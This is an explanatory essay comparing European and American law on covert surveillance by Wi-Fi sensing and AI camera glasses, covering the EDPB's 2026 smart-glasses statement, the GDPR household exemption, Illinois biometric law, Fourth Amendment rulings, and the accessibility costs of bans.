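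Enrollment may be easier than it looks. The researchers suggest that a watcher could use the identifying number a person's phone transmits to label her walk on ordinary days, then recognize that walk on a day she leaves the phone behind, perhaps to attend a protest. Phones now often disguise that number, which would make this harder. But if the method worked, leaving her phone behind would no longer keep her from being identified.

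Wi-Fi sensing in homes comes closest to laboratory conditions because only a few people live there, the appliances stay put, and a watcher can observe the same residents for months. A neighbor could conceivably learn which of them was at home. Kyllo v. United States, the ruling on police use of a thermal imager on a house, doesn't restrict private neighbors, but it would probably require police to get a warrant unless courts decide that Wi-Fi equipment is now too common for the ruling to apply.

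The IEEE 802.11bf standard could remove some of the difficulties by letting Wi-Fi devices take measurements specifically for sensing, so that researchers don't have to rely on by-products of ordinary traffic. Todt and colleagues criticized the plan for lacking privacy protections, and their institute, KIT (2025), called urgently for safeguards in the standard. Encrypting the reports would stop outsiders from reading them, but it might make older devices incompatible and would not protect against whoever runs the network.

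### Where an indicator could go

Makers of wearable recorders can choose to add a recording indicator. The wearer switches the recording on, and a sound can reach the people whose voices the microphone picks up. Apple has already built such a sound into Live Rewind, so its watches could also chime when Siri Recap starts. A visible symbol on the watch might alert someone who arrives after the chime, if she looked at the wearer's wrist and knew what the symbol meant.

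Wi-Fi sensing has no comparable gesture or object for people to notice. The router looks the same whether or not anyone is analyzing its signals, and the listening equipment may be a laptop outside the building that transmits nothing. A light on the router could show that the owner had turned sensing on, but not that someone outside was listening. One of the researchers told Physics World that wireless networks "are invisible and raise no suspicion". Todt and colleagues call the effect an "inverse panopticon". The panopticon was a prison designed so that inmates would behave because a guard might be watching at any moment, but people around Wi-Fi act as though nobody is watching them.

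Consent law doesn't fill the gap either, because the wiretap statutes protect what people say and so don't cover someone who crosses a room in silence. A café owner could post a sign about Wi-Fi sensing, and customers could then go elsewhere, but someone recording the reports from a parked car is unlikely to post one.

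## The law for private wearers: the European statement of October 2026 and American rules

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a man acting on his own who films strangers with camera glasses, and American wiretap law protects only what the strangers say. European law also covers their images. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to almost anyone who processes information about an identifiable person, and filming such a person counts as processing. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is a *controller*, who needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people what he is doing with their data. The GDPR has no equivalent of the public exposure rule, so it still protects people when they are on the street.

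On October 13, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the member states' data protection authorities, explained how these duties apply to camera glasses in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). According to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026), the 36-paragraph statement binds no particular company and names no manufacturer. But the Board's members also enforce the GDPR, so the statement is good evidence of how they will treat Meta and its competitors.

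### A camera that looks like eyewear

The Board singled out glasses because people can't easily tell them from ordinary eyewear, which makes recording "near invisible or hidden". It added that their microphones may pick up conversations the wearer has no part in, and that combining the glasses with face or voice recognition creates a high risk to people's rights in public places.

It also considered people who recognize the glasses. They may still dislike that the wearer might be filming, and may behave less spontaneously and more conventionally to be safe. A better recording light would help little, because it reassures only people who trust that the glasses aren't recording when it is off.

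*Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium by the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, traces regulators' concern about the missing cue to working papers from 2014 and 2015, soon after Google Glass went on sale. The compendium also mentions that some authorities doubt the value of recording lights, because nobody has tested them comprehensively in the field.

*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a German survey by HateAid, an organization that supports victims of online abuse. In it, 61 percent of adults did not correctly recognize the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid wants a German sales ban on one of the models, so it had an interest in high figures, and recognizing a light in a survey is different from spotting one on the street. But if the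 61 percent figure is roughly right, most bystanders would not know from the light that they were being recorded, even if they all saw it.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activity. Under this *household exemption*, a wearer who shows a video only to a relative or friend, or uses the glasses to translate a private conversation, has no duties under the regulation. The Board wrote that authorities must interpret the exemption narrowly, citing three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

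In *Lindqvist* (2003), a catechist in a Swedish parish had put up web pages about her colleagues. The judges held that the exemption could not cover information that an indefinite number of people could read. In *Buivids* (2019), a man had filmed Latvian police officers while he gave a statement at their station, then posted the video on YouTube. The judges denied him the exemption for the same reason but left open whether he could rely on the special rules for journalism.

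*Ryneš* (2014) went further, because nobody had published the footage. After vandals repeatedly broke his windows, František Ryneš mounted a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic. It also covered the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke another window, the police used the footage to identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the camera. The judges ruled that surveillance covering even part of a public space is not purely personal, but that protecting one's home could justify it.

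The Board cited *Ryneš* for the general point that the exemption is narrow, and left the rest to case-by-case assessment. It didn't adopt a literal reading of the case, which could make every tourist who films a square a controller, even if he shows the video to no one. That seems sensible for a thirty-second holiday clip, which has little in common with a fixed camera that films the same footpath day and night. Glasses that take a photograph every few seconds all day would be much closer to Ryneš's camera.

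The Board was less clear about strangers in clips that stay private. Under the statement, the exemption depends on who receives the clip, so a man could film a woman on a beach and send the clip to one friend without breaking the GDPR. The Board's press release, however, describes a wearer who records family members or friends, which suggests that who is filmed matters too. Other laws, including criminal law, may apply either way.

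### Why makers cannot leave notice to wearers

The wearer's exemption does not extend to the companies involved. Suppose a wearer asks the AI assistant what dish he is looking at, and the picture includes the family at the next table. He may be acting in a purely personal capacity, but the company that analyzes the picture can be a controller, and so can the manufacturer if it helps decide how and why the picture is processed. The Board wrote that controllers "should not rely on the users' actions" to inform the family, so a company cannot meet its own duty by telling customers in the manual to ask first.

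The company has no relationship with the family, so it can't easily inform them itself. For this reason, the Board considered privacy notices inadequate, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). It thought valid consent would be difficult to obtain, and ruled out asking for it after the recording. That leaves *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people affected. The Board did not exclude this basis, but thought a company would find it particularly difficult to justify using bystanders' images for AI training, or for other commercial purposes beyond what the wearer had asked for, because bystanders wouldn't expect such use.

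The Board's alternative is to make recording obvious. *Smartbrillen sind „hohes Risiko für Grundrechte und Freiheiten“* (Reuter, 2026) lists the Board's suggestions, which include lights that stay on long enough for people to understand them, shutter sounds, commands the wearer must speak aloud, notifications on bystanders' phones, and frames that look different from ordinary ones. The Board wanted these signals to be difficult or impossible to disable, and it wanted covering a light to stop the recording, as it already does on Meta's second-generation glasses. It noted in a footnote that people may mistake a white light, the color Meta uses, for a reflection of the sun.

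The Board's suggestions would apply to pictures that an AI assistant processes as well as to videos that the wearer saves, so they would rule out the "super-sensing" mode that Meta reportedly planned to run with the light off. They are much weaker as a standard, because the Board wants lights to be visible "in many lighting conditions" but doesn't specify how bright they must be or how many bystanders must notice them. A manufacturer could brighten its light a little and argue that it had complied.

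Lawmakers may also weaken the Board's warning about AI training. Eight days after the statement, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on changes to the GDPR. Its text would explicitly recognize legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training. Soares reports that it also drops the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes continue despite a person's objection. A bystander who doesn't know she was filmed can't object anyway, so the changes would affect her mainly by making it harder for a regulator to stop the practice on her behalf.

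### Germany's law against disguised cameras

German law directly protects the cue by banning devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secretly recording other people. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of the law against Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone, and told parents to destroy the doll.

In August 2026 the agency saw no basis for banning camera glasses because their light makes recording recognizable, according to Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*. Hamburg's data protection commissioner disagreed. His office took apart a first-generation pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, examined the accompanying app and published a 53-page report on September 10. According to Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, the report found that people could perceive the light only to a limited extent and that using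 the glasses is lawful only in exceptional cases. Whether the glasses can legally be sold in Germany may therefore depend largely on how noticeable a 2-millimeter light is, and the commissioner's office has the better evidence on that because it examined the light.

According to heise online's *DSGVO-Falle Smart Glasses* (2026), the conference of German data protection authorities said on September 24 that wearers are liable when they film other people and that a light does not sufficiently inform those people. It also called on politicians to act. The Hamburg office also considered wearers responsible alongside Meta. This is compatible with the Board's statement, since a wearer and Meta can both be controllers for the same recording, but enforcement would be very different. An authority can order one manufacturer to change millions of glasses, but it would have to find and investigate wearers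 one at a time.

### Bans on places and sales

On September 2, Hamburg's state parliament adopted a motion calling for bans on smart glasses in public transport and swimming pools. The motion itself does not forbid anyone to wear them. The two places raise different problems because swimmers are nearly undressed and seldom need a camera, while some passengers need help finding the right train.

Dutch authorities and campaigners have focused on buyers and sellers. The data protection authority examined six models and on November 19 advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use yet. It also urged venue owners to ban them. A week later several organizations asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by December 24. The eyewear chain Hans Anders had already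 stopped selling the Ray-Ban model in its Dutch and Belgian stores.

In Germany, the federation of consumer organizations sued Ray-Ban in November for not telling buyers that using its smart glasses in public can breach privacy law. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common European position, but Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, has expressed confidence in the existing rules. Australian regulators have also begun moving from warnings to restrictions, according to *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026).

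### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts *remote biometric identification*, software that identifies people at a distance without their involvement. Police may not use it on live footage from public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need authorization first. This ban concerns law enforcement, so it doesn't apply to a man who uses such software to identify a woman on his train. The act also places duties on users of AI, but it exempts purely personal use.

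The EU's AI Act does more to regulate the companies that a private wearer would rely on. It bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and it treats systems for remote biometric identification as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation. The GDPR is stricter still, since a company that identifies people by their faces normally needs their explicit consent, which a passerby can't give before the glasses have captured her face.

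### American rules for the same wearer

No American federal law gives bystanders comparable general protection. The privacy tort seldom covers pictures taken in public, so a bystander has to find a statute that covers what the wearer did.

The most powerful of these laws is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A private party must inform a person in writing and get her written release before collecting a scan of her face geometry. The act counts individuals as private parties, so it could apply to a wearer as well as to a company. She can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs.

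But the act doesn't restrict photography, and two rulings show how glasses with face recognition might fall outside it. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because the company had analyzed his face in pictures his friends uploaded. A federal appeals court rejected his claim because the numbers Facebook computed to check for a match could not identify him. Glasses that compute a passerby's template, find no match and delete it at once might fall outside the act for the same reason. Meta's dormant code, which kept unrecognized faces for later processing, would be harder to defend.

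In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the face data stored on its customers' phones to unlock them, because the customers controlled that data. Meta could make the same argument about glasses that keep all templates on the wearer's device, as its technology chief has proposed. If that argument succeeded, a bystander would have to sue the wearer, whose name she probably doesn't know.

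Voyeurism laws mainly protect the body. A 2004 federal act makes it a crime to secretly capture images of a person's private areas, even in a public place, but it applies only on federal property and in similar areas. Most states have their own versions, some of which have had gaps. In 2014 Massachusetts's highest court ruled that the state's law did not cover a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on the Boston subway, because the women were not nude or partly nude. Legislators amended the law within days, but it still doesn't prohibit filming a clothed woman's face, walk or conversation, which is what most pickup artists film.

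American officials have also restricted smart glasses in particular places. For example, New York's state courts and courts in Philadelphia bar visitors from wearing them in courtrooms.

### One clip in Hamburg and in Chicago

The table compares how the law would treat the same hypothetical case in Hamburg and in Chicago. A man who is not a journalist uses his glasses to film two women having coffee nearby. He records them for half a minute, including some of what they say, and posts the clip on his public Instagram account.

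| What he does | Café in Hamburg | Café in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Films them in order to post the clip | Falls under the GDPR, so he needs a legal basis and must inform them | Generally lawful |
| Records their quiet conversation | A crime if the conversation is not public | A crime if he records secretly and they reasonably expect privacy |
| Posts the clip | Normally needs their consent | Generally lawful, unless he uses it to advertise something |
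| Identifies them with face recognition | Normally needs explicit consent | Needs a written release |
| Refuses to take the clip down | They can demand erasure, complain to the authority or sue | They can ask Instagram, which generally need not agree |

The requirement to get consent before posting someone's picture is older than the GDPR. Germany enacted it in 1907, after two photographers forced their way in to photograph Bismarck on his deathbed. New York's 1903 law, which followed the flour poster, covers only advertising and trade. The German law generally covers any publication of a recognizable portrait, with exceptions such as news and people who just happen to be in the background.

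The women are better off in Hamburg than in Chicago when he films them, posts the clip or refuses to take it down. The two systems treat their conversation much the same, and both require their permission for face recognition. If he recorded no sound and used no face recognition, they would have almost no claim in Chicago. But they can use the rights in the Hamburg column only if they learn about the clip. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you. If the women find the clip through a friend, they can ask Instagram to remove it and perhaps trace the man through his account. If he never posts it, they may never find out about it and so be unable to use their rights in Hamburg.

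Meta's duties matter most in that situation, because an authority can enforce them without a complaint from either woman. The authority could order the company to fit a more noticeable signal, which the women might see in time to object. American law has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

### When the police want the clip

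If one of the women later becomes a suspect in a theft from the café, and the man gives Chicago detectives the recording they want, the Fourth Amendment doesn't help her because he filmed her as a private person. In *Burdeau v. McDowell*, the Supreme Court even let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen. The amendment would apply if detectives had asked him to film her, since he would then be acting for the government, but courts have long allowed police to use informants who secretly record the people they talk to.

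If he refuses, the detectives could ask Meta for the copy in his account. The ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* concerned location records, but Justice Kagan's reasoning suggests he would have strong protection. She rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by saving a photo that ends up on a company's servers.

The Court did not consider footage of other people, so what its ruling means for the woman is an inference. Kagan's reasoning would probably protect the man's files against a warrantless search without giving the woman any right to object. Fourth Amendment rights are personal. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that two passengers could not challenge a car search that turned up a rifle and ammunition, because they claimed no interest in the car or the seized items. The woman likewise has no claim to the man's account. If detectives broke the law to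 get into it, he could object, but prosecutors could probably still use the clip against her. His rights protect her only if he refuses to cooperate and the police respect those rights.

*Carpenter v. United States* offers the best argument against this inference. Timothy Carpenter did not own or create his phone company's records either, but the Court still let him object to the police obtaining them, because they traced his movements. A half-minute clip does not do that. But if a company kept the recordings of millions of wearers and police could search them by face, the people recorded would be in much the same position as drivers in a plate reader database, except that they could be tracked indoors too. They could argue that the archive, like Google's, gave the government access to all their movements. Justice Gorsuch's property approach would not help them, because they don't own the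 recordings.

Under European law, police who keep or analyze the clip are processing the data of the person it shows, whoever recorded it. An EU directive on law enforcement requires them to have a legal basis and gives her some rights of access and correction. Whether a court would exclude the clip from her trial depends largely on national law. In Ryneš's case, nobody thought that his breach of data protection law cleared the suspects his camera had recorded.

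### Whether existing laws are enough

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, considers new rules for smart glasses premature and argues that critics are repeating earlier panics about cameras and phones (Ambrose (2026), *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*). All fifty states already have laws about recording conversations, courts already ban filming with phones as well as glasses, and someone with bad intentions could livestream from a phone, which has no warning light. Ambrose instead wants lawmakers to target accessories that disable the recording light, as they have banned GPS jammers and covers that hide license plates from toll cameras. The foundation also wants Congress to pass a general privacy law.

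The comparison with phones overlooks that a person livestreaming from a phone generally has to hold it up, which alerts people nearby without a light. Laws about recording conversations don't help someone whom a wearer films in silence. Both of Ambrose's proposals are for new law, so she and the critics disagree largely about whether the rules should single out glasses. A rule against covert recording with any device would meet her objection, though it would affect glasses far more than phones.

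A Boston case supports both sides. In August 2026, according to witnesses, a man in camera sunglasses filmed children at a spray pool on Boston Common while their parents changed them behind towels. He has pleaded not guilty to 69 charges of photographing children's intimate parts, which prosecutors brought without needing a law about glasses. SmarterArticles quotes the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who wrote in *Nature* that the incident shows how bystanders can face "intrusive surveillance without their knowledge or consent". But people at the pool noticed and confronted him. Witnesses said he had also filmed with a phone and followed a family, which gave them more cues than the glasses alone.

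Existing law therefore works best when the conduct is already a serious crime and someone notices it, and worst in cases like the Chicago café, where the filming is lawful and nobody notices. Whether that calls for new law depends on whether being filmed there without knowing it is a wrong in itself. American law has mostly not treated it as one since 1890, while European law now mostly does.

### What bans would cost

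Bans would harm blind people the most. Camera glasses can read a sign aloud, identify an object or warn of an obstacle while leaving both hands free, which helps because a blind person often has a cane or a guide dog's harness in one hand. The G7 authorities also mention glasses that warn people with peripheral vision loss of hazards. Banning the glasses on Hamburg's buses and trains would take this help away when passengers have to find the right platform, a free seat and the exit. Phone apps can do some of the same things, but the user has to hold up the phone and aim it.

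Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, proposes that regulators always check how a rule would affect accessibility, and prefers better design and public education to bans. Bitkom's members have an interest in that conclusion. Its survey found that 43 percent of Germans had used smart glasses or would like to, while 76 percent did not want others to film them with a pair, so many people must have given both answers.

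An exemption for disabled people would preserve most of the benefit, but conductors and lifeguards would have to ask for proof, and users would have to explain their eyesight to strangers. Bitkom also distinguishes between a camera that saves pictures and one that only processes them to perform a function. A venue could use this distinction to allow glasses that describe the surroundings and keep nothing. But staff couldn't tell which kind a customer was wearing unless manufacturers gave the second kind a distinctive frame, as the Board's suggestion of unique designs would permit. Some blind users might accept such a frame as they accept a white cane, while others would reasonably resent having to wear a label to put sighted people at ease.

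Bans could also hinder people who record the police. In 2007, officers on Boston Common arrested Simon Glik for filming an arrest with his phone and charged him under the state's wiretap law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that he had exercised a First Amendment right, and that his recording was not secret because he had held the phone in plain view. In 2020 the same court held that Massachusetts could not punish even secret recording of officers performing their duties in public.

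The glasses' lack of a cue helps such a witness. She can keep her hands visible while filming, and an officer who would order her to put away a phone may not notice. A bright light that she cannot switch off would show him whom to stop. European rules are less favorable to her, because a witness who posts her video publicly loses the household exemption and has to rely on the rules for journalism, as Buivids did. A ban on glasses would harm her less than it would harm a blind passenger, because she can usually still film with a phone, but she would have to do so in full view of an officer who may object.
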